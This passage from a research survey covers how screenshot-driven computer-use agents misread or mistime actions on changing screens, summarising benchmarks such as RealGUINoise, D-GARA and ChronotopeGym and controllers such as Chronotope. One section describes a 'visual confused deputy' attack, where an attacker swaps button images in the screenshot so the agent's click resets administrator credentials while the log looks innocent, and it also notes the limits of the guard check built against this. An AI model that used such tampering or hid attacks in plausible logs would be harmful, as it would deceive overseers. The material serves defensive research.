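*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests skills more basic than clicking. It uses questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question has three close variants, making 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and the five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

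The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, so retrying would not have helped.

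Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest group, 31% of the total, misjudged a position, direction or path. An agent makes a similar judgment when it estimates where a button is. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 on visual ones.

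These error rates don't carry over directly to computer use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, the models answered in words instead of clicking, and an AI judge labelled the causes of the errors. But the results make it less safe to assume that a model that usually reads a screen correctly will always do so.

### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for somebody else's purposes. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that work from screenshots. It defines a visual confused deputy event as one in which the model chooses coordinates to reach one element in the screenshot it received, but those coordinates belong to a different element on the real display. In the notation above, Bind(a, s_u) ≠ T. The model's intention is harmless,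 but the agent uses its authority to click the wrong element.

They give three reasons a click can miss its target: a grounding error, a screen that changes before the click, and a screenshot that somebody altered before it reached the model. To demonstrate tampering, they used a mock security dashboard and swapped the images of a harmless button and one that resets administrator credentials. Clicking what looked like the harmless button opened the reset dialog. No model took part, so the demonstration shows where such a click would land but not how often a model would make it. It also assumes an attacker who already controls the harness and could press the reset button directly. The swap would help hide the attack, because the log would show a model making a reasonable choice from the screenshot it received.

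Ordinary access rules can't prevent this. A rule such as "this agent may not reset credentials" is easy to enforce when the agent calls a function named `reset_credentials`. But `click(450, 320)` is the same call whether it dismisses an alert or resets every password. The rule is about Bind(a, s), but the program enforcing it receives only a. Having the agent's own model check the click doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may misread the screen in the same way again.

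Liu and colleagues therefore put a separate check between the agent and the screen, with two channels:

- The image channel cuts out a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons.
- The text channel compares the model's stated reason for the click with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.

In the basic version, either channel can block the click. The check uses a small model and takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, which is negligible compared with the agent's reasoning time.

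The researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots. The best version follows the image channel, except that the text channel can also block clicks the image channel would allow. It caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. The image channel alone caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks.

These figures are less impressive at realistic error rates. If an agent misses 7.3% of the time, as Astra does on ScreenSpot-Pro, then out of 1,000 clicks the check would block 64 of the 73 wrong ones, but also 104 of the 927 correct ones. About six in ten blocks would be false alarms. The simulated mistakes may also have been easier to spot than real ones, which often land on a similar-looking neighbour. The check did worst in programs such as Premiere and Blender, whose toolbar icons are small and look alike.

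The researchers also tested 20 cases with identical-looking grey buttons, such as "Send" and "Run", half of them dangerous. The image channel caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the text channel caught all ten and raised no false alarms. But the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and the dangerous ones openly described the harm, for example "running a crypto mining script". An agent that has misread the screen would normally give an innocent reason, so this result is better evidence about agents with harmful intentions than about confused ones.

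In another test, Liu and colleagues recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a collection of tasks in which computer-using agents may do damage. The check blocked all seven harmful clicks, but also two of the six safe ones, a legitimate email and a deletion the user had asked for. They note that only one of the seven harmful clicks was a mismatch, in which the agent meant to click "Cancel" but hit "Install Now". The check blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

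Each channel checks separately whether something looks or sounds dangerous, but neither checks whether the button is the one the model meant. On the shop page, the two-kettle button looks ordinary and "buying the kettle" sounds harmless, so the check would probably let the £44 order through. It also can't judge typed text or a harmful sequence of harmless clicks, and it depends on examples from the setting where it runs. When the researchers sorted OS-Harm instructions using examples from a different dataset, the text channel flagged every harmless instruction.

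### The figure of 56.7%

Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of agents' actions miss their intended target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). That figure is almost certainly a task failure rate. *OSWorld-MCP* measured how many tasks agents completed, how well they chose when to use special-purpose tools, and how many steps they took, but not missed clicks. The best single model it tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of tasks when it had those tools and up to 50 steps, so it failed 56.7%.

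An agent can fail a task without missing a click, for instance by misunderstanding the request or running out of steps, and it can miss several clicks and still finish. So 56.7% is not a sound estimate of how often actions miss their targets. Treating it as one weakens two of Liu and colleagues' arguments: that grounding errors are the main cause of the problem, and that tampering would go unnoticed among the agent's routine misclicks. If a modern agent rarely misses a large, clearly labelled button, a click on "Reset Credentials" should stand out.

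### Will better grounding solve the problem?

Liu and colleagues argued that it wouldn't, because even the best models misread screens and would keep doing so for the foreseeable future. They cited scores of 0.8% to 48.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but Astra passed 90% within months, which weakens that part of their argument.

A better argument uses the difference between the two kinds of miss. Let g be the share of actions with a grounding error and c the share of correctly grounded actions whose target shifts before they land. Leaving aside the rare case in which a shift happens to correct an error, the overall miss rate is

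$$g + (1 - g)\,c$$

If the grounding error rate g is 7.3% and the chance c that the target moves before the agent acts is 5% (an invented figure), the agent misses 11.9% of the time. Perfect grounding would only reduce this to 5%, because the button can still move after the model reads the screenshot.

In practice, better models probably reduce c a little as well. A faster model gives the page less time to change, and OpenAI estimated that Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a page may change within a fraction of a second, and the owner of a hostile site can choose when it does. Element references help when a button moves, but not when a price changes. Better reading doesn't help against a tampered screenshot, because a model that reads the false picture more accurately will click the attacker's chosen spot more reliably.

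## How changing content disturbs agents

The banner that pushed the Buy button down 90 pixels did not have to come from an attacker. Shopping sites, news sites and phones routinely change what they display, for example to show ads or announce a call. Some of these changes happen while the model is processing a screenshot, so the screenshot may be outdated by the time the agent acts. But many also cause problems even when the screenshot is up to date.

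### What changes on an ordinary screen

The most common changes affect the observation, the target and the task differently:

| Change | Effect on the observation | Effect on the target | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert that loads late | An early screenshot doesn't show it | Moves down or ends up underneath | None |
| Consent banner | Hides part of the screenshot, though the DOM still lists what is behind it | Can't receive clicks until the banner goes | Adds a step and a choice about tracking |
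| Carousel | Shows one slide out of several | Another slide replaces it every few seconds | The agent may have to wait for the right slide |
| Endless list | Includes only the items loaded so far | Moves when new items arrive above it | "All" and "the last one" have no fixed meaning |
| Page that redraws without navigating | Can change completely while the address stays the same | A new element may replace the old one, so references fail | Text already entered may be gone |
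| Notification | Covers a strip of the screen and may vanish before the next screenshot | Briefly out of reach if it is under the strip | Usually none, unless the message matters |
| Incoming call | Replaces the whole app | Out of reach until the call screen closes | Adds a decision to answer or decline |

These changes can do four kinds of harm, which the kettle page can illustrate:

- **Distraction.** The kettle, its price and its button are all still in view and working, but a flashing offer for toasters appears and the agent responds to that.
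- **Obstruction.** A banner covers the Buy button, or the page hasn't finished loading. The agent has to clear the way or wait.
- **Missed information.** A message that the kettle is available only for collection appears after one screenshot and disappears before the next.
- **Changed meaning.** The agent plans to click the first search result, which was the blue kettle. A cheaper kettle comes into stock, and the first result is now a different product.

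A single event can disturb an agent in more than one of these ways. A consent banner obstructs the button, and it also distracts the agent if the agent follows the banner's link to the privacy settings.

### Most steps change very little

Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, measured how much real web pages change between steps. They used Mind2Web, a set of recordings of people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. For each pair of consecutive actions on the same page, they calculated the share of DOM elements that had appeared or disappeared. The share was zero in 52.9% of these steps, below 5% in 74.4%, and above 90% in only 2.5%. They attribute the changes above 90% to sites that swap in a new view without loading a new page.

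These figures leave out the 22.0% of action pairs in which the person moved to a new page. With those included, about 41% of steps left every element in place and about 24% replaced nearly everything.

An agent that assumes the page is as it left it will therefore usually be right, and an agent trained on recordings like these could come to rely on that assumption. Kwon and Lee's system uses this stability by summarising a page once, when the agent arrives, and then updating the summary only with what has changed. On WebArena, this shortened GPT-5.1's observations by 30%, and its success rate rose slightly, from 45.2% to 47.5%.

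But a small change in the DOM can have a large effect. The pages averaged 2,473 elements, so a 5% change is more than 120 elements, enough for a consent banner or an advert. The measure also doesn't count movement, and a price that rises from £24 to £34 inside an existing element can count as no change. It doesn't separate changes caused by the person's click from changes the page made by itself. Agents are slower than people, so they probably encounter more of the latter.

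### The same tasks with and without disturbances

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of everyday disturbances. It uses saved working copies of websites such as Amazon, the BBC and YouTube, and the source code of five Android apps. It has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on a phone, each with a clean and a disturbed version. The researchers count 42 kinds of disturbance, which they call noise. They list 39 for the web and 7 for phones, so some presumably appear on both lists.

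Seven agents attempted the tasks. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent tried each version of a task three times, and the task counted as a success if any attempt worked.

Every agent did worse on the disturbed screens. Wu and colleagues report the relative loss, which is the share of an agent's clean success rate that disappears:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

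The losses ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent that works through browser tools, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. The most successful agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 16.6%. WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%.

The two phone agents both completed 40.0% of the clean tasks, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E completed 25.7% and AppAgent only 8.6%. A clean score is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent copes with interruptions. However, there were only 35 tasks. Mobile-Agent-E fell from 14 successes to 9 and AppAgent from 14 to 3, so AppAgent's 78.6% relative drop is based on a difference of 11 tasks.

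The size of the loss also depended on the kind of noise:

| Category | Examples | Relative loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, sudden redirects, incoming calls | 35.3% |
| Logical | Regional dialect, misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | CAPTCHAs, scrolling that snaps to sections, menus that open on hover | 23.1% |
| Visual | Consent banners, autoplaying video, small or pale text | 16.0% |

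Temporal noise, the category closest to changing content, did the most damage. But the categories don't separate changing content from static content. The visual category includes consent banners and autoplaying video, along with fonts and letter spacing that never change during the task. Calls and drop-down notifications, which count as temporal, occurred only on phones, where the agents were already weaker. Either could reduce success to zero, but with seven phone disturbances over 35 tasks, each probably affected only about five tasks.

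The researchers also measured the share of runs in which the agent did nothing unsafe. Claude Computer Use's score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest fall among the web agents. Mobile-Agent-E's fell from 100% to 80.0% and AppAgent's from 100% to 54.3%. Some disturbances redirect the agent to a page announcing that it has been hijacked, and arriving there counts as unsafe. The clean version of the task has no such page, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the agents became more reckless.

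Wu and colleagues measured how much an agent's route changed by counting the steps they would have to add, delete or replace to turn a disturbed run into a clean one, then dividing by the length of the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about eight edits for every ten clean steps. Some of these edits are necessary, since closing a pop-up takes an extra click. Two clean runs by the same agent would also differ somewhat, and without a figure for that difference, it is hard to say how much of the 0.81 comes from the disturbance.

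Agents that depart further from their clean runs don't necessarily perform worse. Self-Operating Computer departed furthest, with an average of 1.34, but had the highest success rate. AppAgent departed least, at 0.79, and had the lowest success rate, perhaps because it gave up early.

Each run was limited to ten steps. People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks finished within that limit, but an agent that spends four steps on a banner has only six left. Some agents may therefore have failed because they ran out of steps while recovering. GPT-5.5 judged the results, and on a sample its verdicts matched human judgments 94% of the time for success and 97% for safety. That agreement is good, but GPT-5.5 also drove six of the seven agents.

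Under visual noise, the three agents that click by coordinate lost 6.6%, 10.1% and 12.5% of their success, while the three that choose page elements lost 20.0%, 41.4% and 62.5%. This is surprising because an element reference still works after a layout change that would make a coordinate click miss. One possible reason is that the visual category includes pages embedded in frames and pages switched to another language. These changes alter the structure and text that element-based agents use to find things.

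Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory because the agents also differ in many other ways. The highest figure in each group comes from a phone agent. Each of these two figures could come from as few as eight clean successes, falling to seven for one agent and three for the other.

### Things in the way

Four other benchmarks also test obstruction and help show what makes it difficult. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 152 tasks in Android apps for shopping, maps and social media. When certain words appeared on the screen, a program displayed an interruption, such as a battery warning, a lost connection or a permission request. The agent's answer affected what happened next. For example, if it refused a map app access to the phone's location, the app closed, and if it agreed, the phone opened the settings page.

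Interruptions lowered the scores of all five models, by 17.5 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4%, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained specifically for phone screens, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%.

Most of the dialogs had a button that dismissed them, and agents were good at finding it. Chen and colleagues then removed that option, so that an update notice, for example, offered only "Install Now", and the agent had to go through with the installation and then find its way back to the task. Of the tasks it could complete without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still completed 96.2% when it could dismiss the dialog and 41.3% when it couldn't. For AgentCPM, the figure fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. These agents could usually clear a dialog in one click, but often got lost when it took them away from the task.

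*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) drew its disturbances from recordings of people using websites and desktop programs. Seven were common: actions that had no effect, login pages, CAPTCHAs, adverts, cookie notices, slow loading and lost connections. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the five models tested, completed 21.6% of ordinary tasks and 4.7% of disturbed ones. In one case, an unexpected login page appeared and the model clicked the link to the site again instead of asking a person for help. Repeating that click would have returned it to the same login page indefinitely.

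This comparison is weaker than a paired one because it used different tasks for the ordinary and disturbed conditions, so the disturbed tasks may have been harder even without the disturbances. The models also worked from saved screenshots with one accepted sequence of actions, so any other way of getting past an advert counted as a failure.

In Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, the test, called AnTrap, has 236 Android tasks and ten kinds of trap, with one trap in each run. Several of the traps interfere with the agent itself, for example by shifting its click or giving it an altered screenshot for one step, so the average over all ten isn't a measure of changing screens. Three of them do resemble everyday trouble on a phone:

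| Disturbance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 94.1% |
| Pop-up, alert or full-screen advert | 64.8% | 94.1% |
| Phone stops responding for several steps | 63.1% | 93.2% |
| Phone jumps to the home screen or the list of recent apps | 63.1% | 92.8% |

People hardly noticed the disturbances, so the tasks were still possible. Gan and colleagues also gave the agents 15% more steps in the disturbed runs, so the agents are less likely to have failed only because they ran out of steps.

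*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast on the web. The researchers built ten websites with 149 tasks and scored agents by how many intermediate checkpoints they passed. Pop-ups reduced the average score across eight models from 54% to 43%. Computer science students passed every checkpoint with or without pop-ups, but pop-ups raised their average number of steps from 7.0 to 9.7. When the researchers instead rotated, resized and shifted the page's elements, the models averaged 46%. The models averaged 50% when the researchers cluttered the DOM with hidden decoys and broken-up text, which a person looking at the page might never notice.

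The best agent in each of these tests lost between 9 and 17 percentage points:

| Benchmark | Best agent | Disturbance | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGUINoise | Self-Operating Computer with GPT-5.5 | All kinds on the web | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| D-GARA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dialogs, alerts and crashes | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| AnTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pop-ups, alerts and adverts | 74.2% | 64.8% |
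| StressWeb | o4-mini | Pop-ups | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| GUI-Robust | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Seven everyday disturbances | 21.6% | 4.7% |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the scores measure different things. StressWeb counts checkpoints, while RealGUINoise and AnTrap give each agent three chances at a task. But the loss appears on both phones and the web, and for both large and small models. The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2026, and current ones may lose less.

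### Information that appears between two screenshots

In all of those tests, the agent could usually see the disturbance in its next observation. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, tested what happens when it can't. Their benchmark, DynamicGUIBench, came out in April 2026 and has 149 desktop tasks in which something the agent needs appears after one screenshot and may be gone by the next. They divide the tasks into four groups:

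- A warning or error interrupts the work.
- The task depends on something recent and short-lived, such as the last setting used.
- The items in a list change, so the agent has to choose the newest or cheapest instead of going by position.
- The cue is in a video, a subtitle or a piece of text that appears only briefly.

In one task, a message reports a cache error and tells the user to click "Refresh". An ordinary agent misses the message, ends up on the login page and clicks "Login" repeatedly. Reading the screenshot more accurately wouldn't help, because the message isn't in it.

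On DynamicGUIBench, the best existing agent, based on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed only 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%. Missed information doesn't fully explain these scores, since the same Qwen model completed only 25.8% of the ordinary tasks in OSWorld. DynamicGUIBench has no undisturbed version of its tasks, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from missed information and how much from the models' general weakness at computer tasks. Both models are also well behind current ones.

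Liu and colleagues' remedy, DynamicUI, records the screen continuously. It sorts the frames into three groups of similar images and takes a typical frame from each. A model describes these frames and scores how relevant they are to the task. If none is relevant enough, the program doubles the number of groups and tries again. The agent then receives the highest-scoring frames along with its instructions. A second component corrects the record of what the agent meant to do and what it did, and a third uses another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review progress and advise on the next step.

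With all three components, the Qwen agent's success rate rose from 15.1% to 22.1%, or about ten more tasks. Choosing frames from the recording raised it to only 17.4%, and most of the remaining gain came with the advice from GPT-5.4-mini. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave the advice instead, the complete system scored 11.3%, lower than the 15.1% without any of the components. Recording the screen seems to help, but much of the improvement depends on having a better model to interpret what happened.

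The benefit also varied with the kind of task:

| Needed information | Qwen alone | One extra frame | DynamicUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting warning or error | 25.0% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Short-lived reference | 12.3% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Changing list | 13.6% | 31.8% | 22.7% |
| Brief cue in text or video | 19.2% | 3.9% | 15.4% |

An agent can have a complete recording and still pick the wrong moments from it. For changing lists, one extra frame from the recording worked better than the frames DynamicUI selected, and the agent did best on brief cues with no extra frames. These differences are only suggestive, because the groups are small and the paper's text gives different figures for some of them.

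### When the same thing means something else

An agent can also see everything on the screen and be wrong about what it means. In two of StressWeb's settings, the pages look normal, but a single click only selects some items, which take a double click to open. This was by far the most damaging change Bai and colleagues made. The models passed 26% of checkpoints on average, down from 54%, while the students still passed all of them and needed less than one extra step on average.

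Printing the new rule on the page raised the models' average to only 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 28.9% to 39.4%, but GLM-4.6V stayed at about 21%. The rule was the same throughout each task, so this tests how agents handle an unfamiliar convention more than one that changes halfway. But the results do show agents keeping an expectation after the page has repeatedly failed to meet it. o4-mini, which had the highest scores, used an average of 82 of its 100 steps, compared with 49 on the normal sites.

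An agent's own history can mislead it in a similar way. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which an app crashed just after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o responded correctly to the crash by reopening the app and returning to the search page, where the box now contained a term that the app recommended. It then failed by pressing the search button without retyping its own term, because its history still showed the term as entered, which had been true only before the crash.

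### Practice on disturbed screens

If agents rely on stability because they have mostly learned from stable screens, training on disturbed ones should help. Gan and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successful attempts become more likely. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, once on ordinary Android tasks and then separately on each of the ten traps. For GUI-Owl-7B, the results on the three everyday disturbances were:

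| Disturbance in the test | Before training | Trained on ordinary tasks | Trained on that disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up, alert or advert | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Phone stops responding | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Phone jumps to another screen | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% |

With practice, the model learned to deal with pop-ups, but it improved much less on disturbances that require it to remember where it was and return there. This fits the D-GARA result, in which agents dismissed dialogs easily but struggled with detours. Gan and colleagues suggest that the models depend too much on the current screen and too little on what happened earlier, although GPT-4o made the opposite mistake after the crash.

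Even the gain on pop-ups depended on training with pop-ups alone. A model trained on all ten traps together scored 46.2% on pop-ups, barely better than after ordinary training. The researchers think the mixture may need more examples of each trap. An agent on a phone in daily use faces that mixture, since nobody can tell it in advance which disturbance is coming.

Models that reason at length before acting were no less affected by the traps. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.7% on undisturbed tasks, compared with 52.1% for the standard version, but it lost 6.1 points over all the traps, while the standard version lost 5.8.

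## Actions that arrive after the screen has changed

A banner that loads between two steps is fairly easy to handle, because the next screenshot shows it. If it loads while the model is deciding where to click, it causes more trouble, because the model is working from a screenshot without the banner. This is how the click meant to order one kettle ordered two. An attacker can time a change to fall in this interval, but ordinary delay is enough to cause the failure.

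### Four events in one step

The observation-to-action gap is the time between capturing an observation and the resulting action taking effect. A longer gap makes failure more likely, but its length doesn't show what went wrong. Zhanwen Chen and Tianchun Wang, in *One Step, Four Clocks* (November 2026), therefore record four events in each step:

- **E, environment change:** something that matters to the task changes.
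- **O, observation:** a record of the screen becomes available to the agent.
- **D, decision:** the action becomes final, and the agent can no longer revise it.
- **A, receipt:** the application receives the action.

The change can come at any point in the step. Chen and Wang define four failures, which the kettle page can illustrate:

| Failure | What happens | On the kettle page | What would help |
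|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Relevant information disappears before the agent observes it | A "collection only" notice comes and goes between screenshots | Observing while the model computes |
| Stale | The agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available | The harness already has a picture of the banner, but the click uses the old position | Letting new observations revise the pending action |
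| Invalidated | The action is right at D and wrong by A | The banner loads while the click is on its way to the browser | Delivering the action faster |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The £24 offer ends before the click | Responding sooner |

"Stale" is narrower here than in "stale observation", which covers any observation that no longer matches the state in a way that matters. An ordinary harness captures no new observations while the model computes, so the agent has no newer one to ignore.

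Two of Chen and Wang's runs show why the total delay between observation and action isn't enough to diagnose a failure. In both, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, but the click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation, when the notification had already gone. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the decision became final but before the click arrived, so the change invalidated the action. In the second, it disappeared before the decision became final, but the agent's newest observation still showed it, so the agent missed the change. Chen and Wang conclude that the first run needed faster delivery and the second needed fresher observations.

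Fresher observations would only have prevented a pointless click, though, because the notification was gone. The agent would have had to respond sooner to complete the task. The categories overlap, since both clicks came after the opportunity had closed and so also count as late. They are more useful for deciding what to fix than for counting each kind of failure.

### When an old click still hits

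Suppose a round target of radius r moves at a steady speed v. The agent aims at the centre in its screenshot, and the click lands a time τ later. By then the centre has moved a distance vτ, so the click misses when

$$v\tau > r$$

For a rectangular button, r is half its size in the direction of movement. The Buy button is 40 pixels high, so with a gap of 5 seconds, the click will miss if the page drifts vertically at more than 4 pixels per second. If the target jumps before the click lands, only the length of the jump matters. A 90-pixel banner that loads before the click will make it miss, however fast the agent is.

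Chen and Wang tested this with a balloon that drifted sideways while Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, decided where to click. They don't give the balloon's radius, so their results can only put limits on it. The same model took 5.3 seconds to respond in their notification task. If it took about as long here, the distances are:

| Speed (pixels per second) | Distance moved in 5.3 seconds | Success of the original click |
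|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 pixels | 100% |
| 2 | 10.6 pixels | 100% |
| 4 | 21.2 pixels | 0% |
| 8 | 42.4 pixels | 0% |

The formula fits for any radius between about 11 and 21 pixels, so this is a weak test. The formula also predicts the sudden drop from 100% to 0% when the model's aim and response time vary little between trials.

The formula suggests two remedies. One is a faster model, since a model that responds twice as fast can hit a target moving twice as fast. The other is for the harness to observe the screen again just before it clicks, so that τ becomes the age of the newest observation. Chen and Wang tested the second remedy at 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, keeping the model call and the arrival time the same and changing only which observation supplied the coordinates. Clicks always missed when they used the first observation and always hit when they used the latest one.

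### Paused, Replay and Live

The balloon is one of five tasks in ChronotopeGym, Chen and Wang's test environment. Each task changes something different while the agent is thinking:

| Task | What the agent must do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearing Notification | Click a temporary button | The button disappears |
| Moving Balloon | Click the balloon | Its position |
| Expiring Authenticator Code | Type the four-digit code on the screen | The code |
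| Displaced Button | Click "Continue" on a form | A banner pushes the button down |
| Reversing Trading Signal | Buy, sell or wait according to a fixed rule | Which choice is right |

Each task runs under three conditions. In Paused, the task stops while the agent computes and acts, while in Live it continues. Replay shows the agent the same changing screens as Live, at the same times, but still accepts an action that was valid for the first screen. If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing screens led it to choose worse actions. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, its action was reasonable but arrived after the task had changed.

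Qwen3.8-27B clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial, but missed it in every Live trial because it took 5.3 seconds to act and the notification lasted 4 seconds. Its score also fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live on the trading signal and on the balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, even though its actions arrived before the deadline. Another agent, which used separate models to plan and to locate targets, scored 96% in Replay and 29% in Live.

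A test that waits for the agent can therefore hide a serious weakness. But these drops are weak evidence of how often ordinary websites cause such failures. Chen and Wang chose the speeds and deadlines to expose timing problems, and included only agents that had already passed the Paused version. The agents also ran on a single Nvidia GB10 chip, where the model produced about 12 tokens a second, so a hosted model may respond sooner.

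### Keep, restart or update

Once the harness notices that the screen has changed, it can keep the pending action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the part of the action that is out of date. Chen and Wang compared the three with Qwen3.8-27B, running 100 trials of each:

| What changed | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
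| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stops | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Authenticator code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Banner moves the button once | 0% | not reported | 100% |
| Named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 99% |

At 2 pixels per second, the click was certain to succeed without a restart and certain to fail with one. This is surprising because the restarted model works from a newer screenshot. According to the formula, its click should miss only if more time passes between screenshot and click than without the restart.

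The way the restart worked probably explains it. The harness restarted the model once the balloon had moved 6 pixels, which takes 3 seconds at 2 pixels per second, and restarting more than doubled the response time, adding as much as 6.1 seconds. If the harness took the new screenshot at 3 seconds and the click landed at about 11, the balloon moved about 16 pixels between the two, compared with 10.6 for the original click. At 1 pixel per second, the balloon needs 6 seconds to move 6 pixels, and the original click had probably landed by then, so there was nothing to restart. Chen and Wang don't report when the harness took the second screenshot, so this explanation is an inference from their other figures.

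Restarting worked well when the screen changed once and then stayed still. If the screen keeps changing, the second answer can also go out of date. Updating avoids this because it takes a median of only 1.2 milliseconds.

But updating an action's target only works if the action is still correct. In the trading task, when the signal changes from "buy" to "sell", finding the buy button's new position doesn't help because the agent should no longer buy. Likewise, the agent shouldn't buy a kettle if its price rises above the user's limit while the model is thinking. The harness has to send this kind of change back to the model, even though that takes several more seconds.

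### Chronotope

Chen and Wang built a controller called Chronotope that chooses among these responses. It keeps capturing the screen while the model computes, and keeps a compact record of which observations and earlier actions each decision depends on. When the model proposes an action, Chronotope checks it against the newest observation, then keeps the action, replaces an outdated position or value, or asks the model to decide again. It can also leave a position blank and fill it in at the last moment. A harness that only checked for changes would cancel the action instead of trying to repair it.

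In a comparison, Chronotope and Agent S3, an existing agent framework, used the same 27-billion-parameter model. With 16 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of Live trials and Agent S3 in 88%. With 8 seconds, Chronotope still succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did. Neither could meet a 1-second deadline. Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% shorter than Agent S3's.

Most of that saving has little to do with changing screens. Of the 85.5 percentage points, 61.4 came from having the model write less, because Agent S3 spends much of its time describing the screen, checking its previous step and planning in prose. Another 16.2 came from a lighter method of locating targets, and 7.1 from shorter inputs. Chronotope runs its control logic on the graphics chip next to the model, which Chen and Wang present as a main feature of the design, but this reduced total response time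 by only 2.4%. An ordinary agent could presumably get much of this speedup by writing less before each action.

Chronotope also depends on update routines that Chen and Wang say are specific to their tasks. One finds the balloon and another reads the code. They considered having another model work out what to update, but the extra calls would bring back the delay. An element reference could handle part of the updating on a web page with a good accessibility tree, but on a canvas or a remote desktop, somebody would have to write a routine for each kind of target. Even with updates, the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached only 69% on the balloon task at 8 pixels per second, though that was up from zero.

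### Watching between actions

A controller can only use newer observations if something captures them. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) separates observing from acting. Its software samples the screen about three times a second and skips a frame if fewer than 1% of its pixels have changed. At each step, it passes the model up to five frames and a transcript of any speech. The model also writes a short description of what is new, which stays in its history after the images are gone.

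DynaCU-Bench, the benchmark used to test the interface, has 100 browser tasks in ten families, such as following a meeting, watching a screen recording or responding to a message before it disappears. In one task, the agent has to count how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent", but the page rotates through the reviews, so no single screenshot has the answer. With the interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 collected the reviews over three steps and answered correctly.

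All the models did better with the interface, but part of the gain came from the format of the input. The software also gives the model a structured history and a list of the page's elements, so Li and Shi ran a version with this format but without extra frames or sound:

| Model | One screenshot per step | New format only | Full interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 57% | 82% |
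| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 48% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 46% | 69% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 34% | 55% |
| Fara-7B | 17% | 21% | 34% |

The format accounts for about a quarter to just over half of each model's gain. It also helped on pages that never change. Claude completed all 50 such tasks with the interface and 43 without it. Two more runs of Claude with the full interface scored 78% and 76%, so 82% is slightly high.

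Sound accounts for much of the rest. Claude gained 44 tasks overall, and 25 of them were in the podcast, meeting and phone-call families, where it had completed only three without the interface. Without it, agents failed these tasks because they couldn't hear. On purely visual content, the method of choosing frames made almost no difference, and all five methods scored between 56% and 58%. How the model used the frames mattered more. The extra images raised Claude's score by only one percentage point on their own, but by ten when it also wrote descriptions of them. Removing the images raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45% to 57%.

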